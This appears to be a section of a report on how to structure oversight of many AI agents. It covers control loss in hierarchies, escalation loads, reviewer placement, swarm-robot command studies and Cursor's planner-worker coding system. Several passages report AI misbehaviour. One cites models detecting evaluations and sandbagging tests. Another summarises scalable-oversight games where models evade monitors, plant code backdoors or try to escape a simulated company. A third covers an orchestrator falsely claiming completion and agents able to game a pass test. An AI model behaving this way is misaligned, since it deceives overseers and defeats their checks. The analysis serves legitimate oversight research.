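*Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses Williamson's approach to simulate other remedies in organisations with three to eleven levels. One is a dual hierarchy, in which a second chain of overseers passes on the same instruction. After five links, a single chain would lose 41 per cent of the instruction. If the two chains lost parts independently, only 17 per cent would be missing from both (0.41 × 0.41). However, two chains that run on the same AI model would probably lose many of the same parts.

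Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn are more pessimistic than Williamson. They let the quality of communication vary over time in a simulation and conclude that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. A hierarchy is uncontrollable in their sense when so little reliable information reaches the top that the people there can no longer work out what is wrong. They conclude the same about organisations without a strict hierarchy. So even if they are right, their result doesn't favour a particular depth.

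Workers may also ignore instructions that reach them intact. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, show that the height of the hierarchy then sets no limit on the size of the firm if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them, but that loss of control may set one if they can. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think the no-limit result needs implausible extra assumptions, and they cite a mathematical refutation from 1981.

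Whether a worker can recognise a check also matters when the worker is an AI agent. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which advanced language models detected that they were being evaluated, and in which some deliberately underperformed on tests. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a check would need closer supervision than its record suggests, and adding layers wouldn't solve that. The pay part of Calvo and Wellisz's analysis has no obvious counterpart for AI, since agents earn no wages.

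### Speed, cost and specialisation

Other economists study how long information takes to process, leaving aside distorted messages and disobedience. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judges an organisation by how many processors it needs and by the delay between receiving information and acting on a decision. The table shows this trade-off. With 251 overseers, the engineer gets her overview in 84 minutes, while 33 overseers take 256 minutes. She would need 67 hours to read 1,000 reports by herself.

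The trees in the table could be faster. With a span of 10, the engineer and the ten overseers just below her do nothing for the first 40 minutes while the bottom layer reads. They could spend this time reading some of the workers' reports directly, so that those reports skip a layer or two.

*Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* notes that Radner's model concerns associative computation, in which the answer doesn't depend on how the data are grouped. Counting failed tests is an example, because adding up subtotals gives the right total. Checking whether 1,000 code changes work together isn't associative, because two changes in different branches of the tree may each look fine in a summary and still conflict. The model therefore fits AI agents well when they collect and count things, but poorly when their outputs interact. The paper also points out that additional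 managers speed up a single task in some models, and in others let the organisation handle tasks that arrive faster.

Keren and Levhari's *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (1979) finds that spans should get wider towards the bottom to minimize the combined cost of managers' wages and slow decisions. The following trees, which all have three layers and 1,000 workers, show why. Each report again takes 4 minutes to read.

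| Span at the bottom, middle and top | Overseers | Time until the top has read reports on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 5 | 56 | 140 minutes |
| 10, 10, 10 | 111 | 120 minutes |
| 5, 10, 20 | 221 | 140 minutes |

The tree that widens towards the bottom takes as long as the one that widens towards the top but needs only a quarter of the overseers, because most overseers are in the bottom layer. The tree with equal spans is the fastest of the three but needs twice as many overseers as the one that widens towards the bottom. Keren and Levhari likewise find that spans should be equal when wages don't matter. They mention evidence that spans widen towards the bottom in businesses and are more uniform in armies, which care less about cost. General Hamilton had recommended from experience that spans widen towards the bottom.

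AI overseers require computing time instead of wages. Where computing is cheap relative to the losses from delay, the argument for wide spans at the bottom is weaker. Keren and Levhari's model includes only wages and delay, so it omits the risk that an overseer of 20 coding agents will miss errors that an overseer of five would catch.

In *The Firm as a Communication Network*, Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) model organisations whose members need time to absorb information. People who specialise in one kind of information absorb it faster, but they then have to communicate with the other specialists. In the model's efficient organisations, information flows to a centre, and people delegate to subordinates only when they are overloaded.

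This carries over to AI agents if they keep what they have read. An overseer that has handled pricing questions all morning already has the pricing code in its working memory, while a fresh copy would have to read it first. The advice to delegate only under overload also fits Kim and colleagues' results, in which centralised teams did no better on average than a single agent. Under this advice, an engineer would add a layer only when an existing overseer can't keep up.

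### Passing only the hard problems up

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) gives another reason for having layers. In his model, workers learn to solve common problems and ask for help with the rest. A smaller group of specialists solves the less common problems and passes the rarest ones to an even smaller group above them. This avoids having to teach everyone everything, but each question takes up a specialist's time. If asking becomes easier, workers need to know less and each specialist can serve more of them. If learning becomes easier, workers solve more problems themselves.

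Garicano's model assumes that upper layers know more than lower ones, which isn't true when an orchestrator runs on the same AI model as its workers. Sending a hard problem to that orchestrator helps only if it has more context, better tools or the authority to decide. Garicano's model fits better when the upper layers are human experts or stronger AI models that are too expensive to use for everything.

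It also matters how many problems the lower layers solve. Let each worker send r requests an hour and each overseer have s direct subordinates. Each overseer settles most requests and passes a share q up. A first-layer overseer then receives r × s requests an hour and passes on r × s × q. An overseer in the second layer receives that many from each of s subordinates, or r × s × (s × q) in total. Each further layer multiplies the load by s × q again:

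load per overseer at layer k = r × s × (s × q)^(k − 1)

If each worker makes 3 requests an hour, each overseer has a span (s) of 10, and each layer passes up a fifth (q) of the requests it receives, then s × q is 2, so the load per overseer doubles at each layer.

| Share passed up | First layer, per overseer | Second layer, per overseer | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 an hour | 15 an hour | 7.5 an hour |
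| 10% | 30 an hour | 30 an hour | 30 an hour |
| 20% | 30 an hour | 60 an hour | 120 an hour |
| 30% | 30 an hour | 90 an hour | 270 an hour |

The load on each overseer stays level from layer to layer if q, the share of requests passed up, is exactly 1/s, where s is the span. It grows towards the top if q is higher. With a span of 10 and layers that settle 80 per cent of their requests, each overseer gets twice as many requests as one in the layer below. If AI overseers take 30 seconds per request and each one in the bottom layer gets 30 requests an hour, the three layers are busy 25, 50 and 100 per cent of the time, and requests that arrive at random will pile up at the top. If the engineer is at the top and takes 4 minutes per request, she can answer at most 15 an hour, so each of the two layers below her would have to settle about 93 per cent of what reaches it.

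For a fixed number of workers, adding layers reduces the number of requests that reach the top. The 1,000 workers send 3,000 requests an hour in total. If each layer passes up 20 per cent of the requests it receives, about 5 an hour reach the engineer in the five-layer tree, compared with 120 in the three-layer tree and 600 in the two-layer tree. However, the five-layer tree was also the worst at preserving her instructions.

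Fewer requests may also reach the top because lower overseers are settling problems they should have passed on. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 requests need the engineer's own judgment, and each overseer recognises such a request 80 per cent of the time. In the two-layer tree, one overseer has to recognise each request, so 48 of the 60 reach her. In the three-layer tree, two overseers must recognise it in turn, and about 38 reach her. In the five-layer tree, four must recognise it, and only about 25 reach her. The engineer in the five-layer tree has a light workload, but lower overseers make about 35 decisions an hour that she should have made.

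The share of requests passed up to the next layer won't be constant either. The second layer receives the requests that the first couldn't settle, so they are probably harder. An overloaded overseer may also start passing on requests without trying to answer them. If the second-layer overseers in the example did this and passed on 40 per cent instead of 20, the engineer would receive 240 requests an hour instead of 120.

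Layers help most when many requests have the same cause. If an expired password stops all 1,000 workers, each first-layer overseer can combine ten identical requests into one, and each second-layer overseer can do the same. The engineer then gets ten requests instead of 1,000. This works only if the overseers notice that the requests are the same and have permission to combine them.

### Evidence from human organisations

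Studies of real organisations don't agree on one best span. Jody Hoffer Gittell's *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* (2001) supports narrow spans. She studied flight departures at nine sites of four US airlines, where ground staff, gate agents and crews have to work together under time pressure. Groups with fewer people per supervisor had better coordination and departure performance. Gittell attributes this to supervisors of small groups having time to coach and work alongside their staff.

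Nine sites are a small sample, and the airlines differed in many ways besides their spans. Her explanation may also apply only partly to AI. An overseer can correct an agent during a task, but unless someone saves the lesson in shared instructions, a new copy of the agent will start without it.

Most of the other evidence comes from Texas school districts. Meier and Bohte reported in 2000 that districts with narrower spans had better student results. Theobald and Nicholson-Crotty found in 2005 that the effect of span depended on which goal they measured. Tomašev and colleagues cite another study, by Bohte and Meier, for the claim that getting the structure right matters most when tasks are complex. These studies compare districts as they are, and a district that can afford more administrators may do better for other reasons.

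The best number of pupils or baggage handlers per supervisor is a poor guide to the best number of coding agents. The airline study is useful mainly because it suggests that a narrow span gives supervisors time to help and correct the people they oversee. If AI overseers don't use the extra time this way, a narrow span only adds layers.

### Where to put the checks

An extra layer catches errors only if its overseers have the capacity to check. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, works out how much checking a given standard requires. In its simplest form, the calculation treats each piece of work as either right or wrong:

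final quality = raw quality + (1 − raw quality) × catch rate × share reviewed

Suppose agents get 55 per cent of their work right, a reviewer catches and corrects 65 per cent of the errors in the work it reviews, and the goal is for 80 per cent of the work to be right. The reviewer then has to review 0.25 / (0.45 × 0.65) = 85 per cent of all the work. Even if it reviews everything, only 84 per cent will be right, so no review schedule could reach 90 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent would require better agents, better reviewers or a different way of dividing the task.

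This limits span in a way that fan-out does not account for, and more reliable agents raise the limit considerably if the standard of work stays the same. A reviewer who can check ten pieces of work an hour can cover 11 agents that each produce one piece an hour and get 55 per cent right. If the agents got 75 per cent right, the reviewer would need to check only 31 per cent of the work and could cover 32 agents.

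Azevedo assumes that the catch rate stays the same however busy reviewers are, which is too optimistic if they rush. If the rate fell from 65 to 50 per cent, reviewing everything would bring quality to only about 78 per cent, short of the goal. In the paper's simulations, a shortage of review capacity lowered quality by 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the worst of the three other problems lowered it by 0.035. But the simulations share the theory's assumptions, so they show that the calculations are consistent, not that real systems behave this way. The one more realistic example is a reconstructed software project with 2,400 items.

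The paper also recommends placing scarce reviewers upstream first, close to where the work begins, especially when one agent's output feeds several others. Suppose one agent writes a pricing module and three others build on it, and each of the four gets its own part right 90 per cent of the time. Without checks, each of the three final products is right 81 per cent of the time. A reviewer that catches half the errors in the pricing module raises all three to 85.5 per cent. Putting the same reviewer on one final product instead would raise the average across the three to only 84.2 per cent.

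The advice is less convincing for a plain chain, in which each agent works on the previous agent's output. If five agents each get their part right 90 per cent of the time, the final result is right 59 per cent of the time. By the paper's own equations, one reviewer that catches half the errors raises this to 62 per cent at the start of the chain and to 80 per cent at the end, where it can also catch errors from earlier steps. An early check still keeps later agents from wasting work on a mistake, and a mistake may be easier to spot before others have built on it. But if only the final result counts and the reviewer catches errors equally well everywhere, the best place for the reviewer is the last step.

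If every step is reviewed, quality is 91 per cent after five steps and then hardly falls, however long the chain gets. Under Williamson's multiplication, it would be 12 per cent after 20 steps. Adding layers therefore does much less harm if each layer can catch errors from earlier layers as well as its own.

Average quality can hide the risk of relying on a shared source. Azevedo finds that when two agents build on the same source and a third combines their work, sharing the source reduces average quality by less than 1 per cent. But when the source fails, the quality of the combined result falls by 29 per cent. Comparing the two agents' outputs wouldn't reveal a mistake they both copied, so Azevedo recommends correcting the source rather than only the combined result.

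### When the overseer is weaker than the agent

In all the arrangements above, layers help overseers cope with large numbers of agents. They could also help a weak overseer supervise a much stronger agent. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies a chain in which a trusted AI model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that works, the stronger model counts as trusted and oversees the next one, so every step has to succeed for the chain to reach the strongest model.

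They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to evade it, and rate both sides with the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning depends on how many points its opponent is ahead:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(lead / 400))

An overseer that is 400 points behind wins 9 per cent of the time. If a model in the middle splits the gap into two steps of 200 points, the chance of winning falls to 6 per cent, because the overseer must win both steps and wins each one only 24 per cent of the time.

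The result changes if the game favours the overseer, for example because hiding a fault is harder than finding it. Suppose overseeing gives a model a 300-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. A single step across the 400-point gap then leaves the overseer 100 points behind and succeeds 36 per cent of the time. With two steps, each overseer is 100 points ahead, and both succeed 41 per cent of the time. With three steps, all succeed only 38 per cent of the time, because there are more chances to fail. In the calculations by Engels and colleagues, the best number of steps rises with the gap when the game favours the overseer, but a single step appears to be best when it favours the opponent.

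To get realistic values, they had language models play four games against each other and used Chatbot Arena ratings as a measure of general ability. They then calculated the best chain for a 400-point gap in those ratings.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success with the best number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
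| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses would be right half the time, so the debate result is less impressive than it looks. Success generally falls further as the gap grows. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, but one step is best for larger gaps, because stronger models improved more at planting faults than at finding them.

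Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and calculated the results for chains by multiplying the chances, which assumes the steps are independent. But two overseers with the same blind spot could fail together, and a model that deceived one overseer might then help the next model deceive its own overseer. The opponents were models instructed to evade oversight, so the percentages don't apply to coding agents that make honest mistakes. The estimates also may not hold for current models, because the games used models from 2025 or earlier.

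## Does separating goals from task command and coordination help people who direct teams and robots?

Adding layers lets an engineer reach more agents, but she can also split up her own job. She would set the goals and limits, and leave task command (who does what) and coordination (avoiding collisions) to other people or to software. The argument for this is that a person can direct more agents if she only sets goals and limits than if she does all three jobs. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that she will catch the agents' mistakes.

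### How effort grows with the number of robots

Michael Lewis, who studies robot control at the University of Pittsburgh, and his co-authors sort commands by how fast the operator's effort (the decisions and actions a task requires) grows with the number of robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) summarises the scheme.

When one command addresses the whole swarm, the operator's effort doesn't depend on the number of robots. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system in which the user marks on a touchscreen map where the robots should concentrate, and the robots work out their own movements. Marking the map takes as long for ten robots as for 1,000. If the robots are independent but each needs its own instructions, effort grows in proportion to their number. It grows faster than that if the robots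 depend on one another. Lewis gives the example of two robots pushing a box by its corners, where the operator must alternate between them to keep the box straight. Ten interdependent robots form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs that may need coordinating.

Suppose that every hour the engineer needs 10 minutes to set and revise goals, 3 minutes per agent for task command, and 1 minute for each pair of agents. With n agents, she needs

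minutes per hour = 10 + 3n + n(n − 1)/2

| Agents | Goal-setting | Task command | Coordination | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 35 |
| 7 | 10 | 21 | 21 | 52 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 45 | 85 |
| 20 | 10 | 60 | 190 | 260 |

If she does all three jobs, she can direct seven agents, since an eighth would bring her work to 62 minutes an hour. If software takes over coordination, she can direct 16. If it takes over task command too, directing takes her 10 minutes an hour however many agents there are. But if she also spends 4 minutes an hour checking each agent's work, she has time for only 12, because checking time still grows with the number of agents.

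The work of setting goals stays constant as agents are added only if the agents share a goal. Twenty agents with twenty unrelated goals need twenty sets of instructions. The agents still need coordinating, and if the software does this badly, the operator has to resolve the conflicts. There is little direct evidence that addressing a whole swarm reduces mental load. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a swarm that organises itself around regions the user marks, but leaves measuring the user's mental load to a later experiment.

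### Three ways to organise the division

Armies, emergency services and management theorists worked on this problem long before anyone had a robot swarm.

Under mission command, an order states the purpose of an operation, the result the commander wants and the limits on how to get it. Subordinate leaders choose the method, and may depart from the plan if circumstances change and the purpose still holds. Commanders settle part of the coordination in advance. Taranta and his co-authors describe planning diagrams on which commanders draw "control measures", which make units responsible for particular areas and stop them from interfering with each other. The engineer does something similar by giving each agent its own folder and forbidding it to change files elsewhere. Mission command depends on subordinates who understand the purpose well enough to improvise. Officers learn to do this through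 shared training, while an agent she started this morning has only what she wrote down.

US fire services developed the Incident Command System in the 1970s after large wildfires in California. An incident commander sets the objectives. An operations section directs the crews, and a planning section tracks people and equipment and writes the plan for the next period. Separate sections handle supplies and money. A safety officer can stop dangerous work immediately, so halting a task doesn't depend on the people trying to finish it.

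This system separates the three jobs quite thoroughly, but it doesn't rely on wide spans. The 2017 edition of the National Incident Management System, the US government's guidance, recommends about five subordinates per supervisor but accepts that incidents often call for a different ratio. An incident commander may be responsible for a thousand firefighters, but reaches them through several layers of supervisors. Here, separation lets the commander reach more people without having many more report directly to the commander.

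Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, drew finer distinctions in his viable system model. The units that do the work largely run themselves. A coordination function keeps them from disturbing each other, for example through a shared timetable. A control function divides resources among them and holds them to account, and it can inspect the work directly instead of relying on the units' reports. Another function monitors the outside world and plans for change, and a policy function sets the organisation's purpose. In the engineer's case, a rule that only one agent at a time may edit a file is coordination, while moving computing budget from one agent to another is control. Beer separated coordination from control because a timetable can settle many conflicts without a manager deciding each one.

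Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, published in August 2026, apply some of Beer's ideas to AI agents in companies. One is an alarm that skips every layer of management and goes straight to the person accountable. Another is that each team should run the whole oversight process for its own agents, within limits that the company sets. They also turn requisite variety, Ashby's law about the range of responses a controller needs, into a condition for deployment:

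human variety × gain ≥ variety of agent behaviour

Gain stands for anything that lets human attention cover more, such as summaries and automatic sorting of problems. The condition must hold at the busiest moment rather than on average. The idea is sensible, but a company would need a credible way to measure all three quantities before it could use the formula to decide how many agents to run.

The framework is a proposal, and nobody has shown that overseers who use it do better. In three studies, Telukunta and colleagues classified published agent failures, 22 software tools and 35 company deployments. They report that 82 per cent of the failures involved more than one of the framework's four layers. That figure describes how failures spread across the framework's own categories, and doesn't compare people who supervise agents this way with people who don't.

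### Which part of the job limits a robot operator?

Experiments with simulated rescue robots come closer to testing the claim, because they removed one part of the operator's job at a time. In *How search and its subtasks scale in N robots*, Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) gave each participant 4, 8 or 12 robots. One group did the full task, setting the robots' paths and operating their cameras to look for victims. A second group only directed the robots to explore as much ground as possible. A third group only operated the cameras, while the robots followed predetermined paths similar to those in the other conditions.

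In the full task, performance improved when the team grew from four to eight robots and got worse when it grew from eight to twelve. Workload rose with every increase in team size, and performance per robot fell. Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier studies that suggested a limit of 8 to 12 robots for direct control. A related paper, *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010), identifies navigation as the limiting part of the task and therefore the best candidate for automation. It recommends that software control and coordinate the robots while people search the images and identify targets.

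This supports handing over task command and coordination, but it doesn't suggest that people should keep only the goals. In the recommended arrangement, the operator still has the detailed job of looking at images from the robots' cameras, and that job grows with the number of robots.

Giving two operators separate robots spares them from agreeing on who handles which one, but it brought at most a small gain in *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009). Among pairs of operators directing 24 robots, those in which each person had 12 searched slightly larger areas than those who shared all 24, but they didn't find more victims.

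In *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (2011), Lewis, Lee and colleagues repeated this comparison and also varied whether people or software planned the routes. Teams performed better when software planned them, but measures of how people worked suggested that they may have been less aware of the situation. A likely reason is that operators learn where the robot is by plotting its route, much as developers without a dashboard refreshed their memory by clicking through their sessions.

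### One commander and more than 100 robots

The largest field tests were part of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two teams built swarms of small drones and ground robots that searched mock towns for markers representing hostages, bombs and other things of interest. At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one user on the team from defence company Northrop Grumman controlled 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

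That user shared the work with two other people. After five large exercises, Taranta and colleagues had settled on three roles. A swarm commander sets the objectives, then makes and revises the plan, but gives the robots no orders. A swarm operator translates the plan into tactics, such as an overhead scan of an area. A health engineer monitors the network and resolves problems with individual robots. Taranta and colleagues report that each role roughly matches what one person could handle without overload. The 174 robots come to 58 for each of the three people, not counting the staff who launched, recovered and repaired the robots. The exercise shows that the division is workable at this scale, but nobody tested how many robots one person could direct without it.

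Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the other team, led by Raytheon BBN, and concluded that one person can. The swarm commander wore a virtual reality headset and stood over a model of the town. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand, and the commander launched it in stages and added tactics, such as surveying a building. Software could choose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. A colleague was responsible for telling the commander which plan and tactics to issue. The commander therefore mostly did task command for whole groups of robots, while other people did much of the goal-setting and software did much of the coordination.

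The researchers measured workload by recording the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise around them. An algorithm turned these measurements into a score every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload.

| Period | Usable scores | Overload | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded shifts | 12,181 | 377 | 3.1% |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes, with visitors watching | 432 | 70 | 16.2% |
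| 16 November, rest of the shift | 1,216 | 57 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 to 14:00, with network failures | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, afternoon, two commanders (one measured) | 1,046 | 0 | 0% |

(The paper gives the overall share as 3.2 per cent, which seems to come from dividing by the scores below the threshold instead of by all of them.)

Overload depended more on what the commander had to do than on how many robots there were. The longest spell of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November. The network kept failing, and the team had just restarted the system with only 30 simulated robots. The commander was writing individual orders that the system didn't carry out. Half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated robots at work, and the scores mostly stayed within the normal range.

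These figures have several limitations. They come from two commanders, who had both helped build the system and used it for hours every week. The algorithm was trained on data from people doing a different task, supervising a simulated aircraft. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model for visual workload, even though watching the display was a large part of the job. Stress also seems to have raised the scores for physical effort. The swarm wasn't always as large as the title suggests, either. On 16 November, the commander sent out 103 different robots, some of them simulated, but not necessarily all at once.

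The results also don't contradict the limit of 8 to 12, which applies to direct control. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that the earlier research used ground robots, which have to deal with kerbs and other barriers, while drones often meet fewer obstacles. Most of the physical robots in her team's swarm could fly and, more importantly, their commander didn't have to steer them.

### Choosing a task or choosing the robots

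The Raytheon BBN system let the commander give an order by naming particular robots, naming a labelled group, or naming only the task and letting the software pick the robots. Naming only the task takes nearly the same effort however many robots are needed, while the effort of picking robots individually grows in proportion to their number. On 16 November, one order was meant to send out close to 60 robots. If picking each robot took 5 seconds, picking 60 by hand would take 5 minutes.

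Adams and colleagues found that workload often rose when commanders wrote their own tactics, especially when they picked the robots. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when he had to do this continually because he couldn't trust the software's choices. In one case, the software was assigning tasks to both real and simulated drones, so he had to go through the launch area and select only simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew standing there.

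This evidence is only suggestive, because it doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Commanders picked robots by hand mainly when something had gone wrong, and the trouble itself may have raised their workload. Still, the evidence points to a weakness in the claim. A person who leaves task command to software can direct many robots only as long as the software works correctly. When it fails, the person has to give dozens of orders instead of one while already dealing with the fault.

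Taking over can also fail when a commander has the authority to stop the drones but lacks a working link or current information. During the shift on 17 November, the team launched real drones in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, and some of the older ones began to fall almost at once. The commander's display was receiving no data from the robots. His colleagues pressed him to hurry, but he couldn't call the drones back until he had fixed the connection, about six minutes after the launch.

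On the last day, two commanders shared the swarm, one taking the east side of town and the other the west. The researchers measured the workload of one of them, who never reached overload even though the team had placed 140 physical robots in the launch area, more than on any earlier shift. Neither commander could see an order the other was preparing until it was sent. When both sent robots to the east side near the end, they had to coordinate by talking. As in mission command, a boundary drawn in advance had spared them most of this coordination until they both needed the same ground.

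### Keeping track of individuals

A person who directs a swarm as a whole may still need to notice when one robot disappears. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested this with 34 people in two studies. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and they had to say its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

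When the swarm grew slightly between clips, people rated their workload the same as or lower than when its size had stayed constant. After a small decrease, they tended to rate their workload the same or higher, as if some of the earlier strain remained. These differences in workload ratings faded with larger changes. But people were less accurate after the swarm grew by eight drones at once, and more accurate after it shrank by eight, than when they had already been watching a swarm of the new size.

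Hunt and colleagues call the effects of the small changes modest, and watching coloured dots for a few seconds is very different from supervising agents for an afternoon. They also acknowledge that software could report a missing drone automatically. Still, the study is relevant because separation encourages people to add many agents at once. If new agents require no extra instructions, the engineer may go from four to twelve in one step, and she will probably find it harder to follow individual agents just afterwards.

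### Stating the goal badly

Someone who gives orders task by task has many chances to notice a misunderstanding. If the engineer only sets a goal, a mistake in it reaches all twelve agents at once. For example, her test for a finished move is a week of matching answers from both databases. The agents could pass it by having the new database forward every query to the old one. If she had been telling agent 4 how to move the refund records, she would probably have noticed that no records were being moved.

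*OrchVis* tries to catch such problems early. It treats a goal as a state of the world, such as having a confirmed flight for under $400, and a task as a procedure that may bring it about, such as searching for flights. The system shows the user its understanding of the goals before any agent starts, and the user can correct them. It then attaches tests that software can run, and scores each goal by the share of hard (compulsory) and soft (desirable) conditions that the result meets:

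score = hard conditions met / all hard conditions + λ × (soft conditions met / all soft conditions)

The weight λ determines how much the soft conditions count. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a trip has ten hard conditions and four soft ones. A plan that meets every hard condition and two soft ones scores 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A plan that breaks one hard condition and meets all the soft ones scores 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. The second plan scores higher despite breaking a hard condition, so the score alone isn't a reliable guide. *OrchVis* separately reports whether the goal was achieved, so a user who checks that report can avoid the problem. The design has had no user study yet, and its tests can only check conditions that the user and the system included.

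### Intervening too soon

Some swarms perform worse if the operator gives a new order before the swarm has finished responding to the last one. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". The fan-out formula's use of neglect time assumes that a robot's performance declines the longer its operator ignores it, but a swarm's performance may improve for a while.

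In the experiment, 21 people each guided 40 simulated robots around a field to find 40 targets. The operator could give the swarm a direction, but each robot received it with a random error. The robots reduced these errors by repeatedly averaging their direction with their neighbours'. Each new direction introduced new errors, so the averaging had to start again. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it together, so a scattered swarm would find few targets. Operators could also tell the robots to keep a set distance from each other, which held the swarm together but could interfere with the averaging.

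Each person did the task three times, in random order. One session had no delay. In another, messages took 10 seconds to travel each way between the person and the robots. The remaining session had the same delay, but the display predicted where the robots would be.

| Average | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
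| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The delay led people to give fewer commands, and the swarm held together better. But people found fewer targets, and the prediction only restored the number to about what it had been without a delay. The experiment supports the idea that frequent orders disturb a swarm, but it doesn't show that waiting improves the result. To test that, researchers could ask operators with no delay to wait for different lengths of time. Participants also did about equally well with two strategies. Some let the direction settle before they restored the spacing, while others restored the spacing early and accepted larger errors in direction.

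AI agents may also need time to adjust to a new goal, even though they don't average their headings. Suppose the engineer's twelve agents take 10 minutes to divide the work again each time she changes the goal. They lose half their time if she changes it every 20 minutes, but only a sixth if she changes it once an hour. However, if the goal is wrong and she leaves the agents alone for an hour, she may have to throw away up to twelve hours of their work.

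## Does the same separation help when AI agents direct other AI agents?

If the engineer only sets goals, she can leave task command to an AI orchestrator, but the same question then arises about the orchestrator's role. It could also write code, settle conflicts between workers and decide when the job is finished, or it could leave some of these jobs to other agents. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, tried several such arrangements in turn while its agents built a web browser.

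### From equal agents to separate roles

The project began in late 2025 with a single agent. Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran it, writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* (2026) that the agent lost track of what it was doing and often claimed success long before the browser worked.

Cursor then ran many agents of equal standing. Each one read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, an agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reports that twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. His later post gives the figure as one to three.

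A lock like this is a single channel even though no overseer is involved. Suppose each agent works for 10 minutes and then holds the lock for another 10. One agent alone completes three rounds an hour. The lock allows only six turns an hour, so twenty agents together complete six rounds, the same number as two agents would.

Cursor next let agents read the file at any time and rejected an agent's change only if another agent had altered the file since the first agent read it. This reduced the overhead, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. According to Lin, this happened because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

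In the next version, a planner worked out the approach, an executor made sure workers carried it out, and a judge then decided whether another round was needed. This solved many of the coordination problems. But each round lasted as long as its slowest worker, and a plan made at the start couldn't adapt to what the workers discovered.

To make the system more flexible, Cursor merged the planner into the executor and later removed the judge. The combined agent could change its plan at any time, but it also began to pause at random, stop running workers, write code itself and claim to be finished when it wasn't. Lin lists nine jobs it had to handle, from exploring the code to merging the results, and concludes that they overwhelmed it.

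So Cursor split the roles again. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal, breaks it into tasks and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a sub-planner, which can do the same. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and reports to the planner when it finishes, including any concerns or departures from the plan. Workers don't communicate with each other. Planners don't know which worker has taken a task, so deciding what needs doing is separate from assigning it.

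Lin told the programmer Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, with about 300 on each machine. A screenshot in Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) shows one machine with nine planners and 111 tasks in progress, or about 12 per planner. That is the same span as the engineer's, but these planners don't supervise closely, since they receive nothing from a worker until it finishes.

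We can't be sure the role split made the difference, because Cursor was improving a working system rather than running an experiment, and it also kept changing its instructions to the agents. But the lead agent had problems when Cursor merged the roles and recovered when it split them again, which is more convincing than a single before-and-after comparison.

### One gate for hundreds of workers

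Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality across the project and was supposed to keep workers from interfering with each other when they merged changes. Hundreds of workers then had to send their work through this one agent. Lin writes that the integrator "created more bottlenecks than it solved", and Cursor removed it.

The finished system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour. If an integrator needed 30 seconds for each, it could handle 120 an hour, or 12 per cent of the peak rate.

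Cursor gave up some checking for speed. When it required every commit to be free of errors, one typo could halt the whole system, because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. It therefore let agents commit small errors, which other agents usually fixed soon afterwards. Lin says the error rate stayed small and constant, but he gives no figures, and he suggests a final round of repairs before a release. Such repairs deal with code that fails a test or doesn't compile, and are less likely to catch a feature that runs well but does the wrong thing.

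### Rebuilding SQLite

In mid-2026, Cursor compared this system with a redesigned one. Both had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without the original code, its tests or internet access. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports how each did on a test suite that the agents didn't know about. The suite runs millions of queries with known answers on a database.

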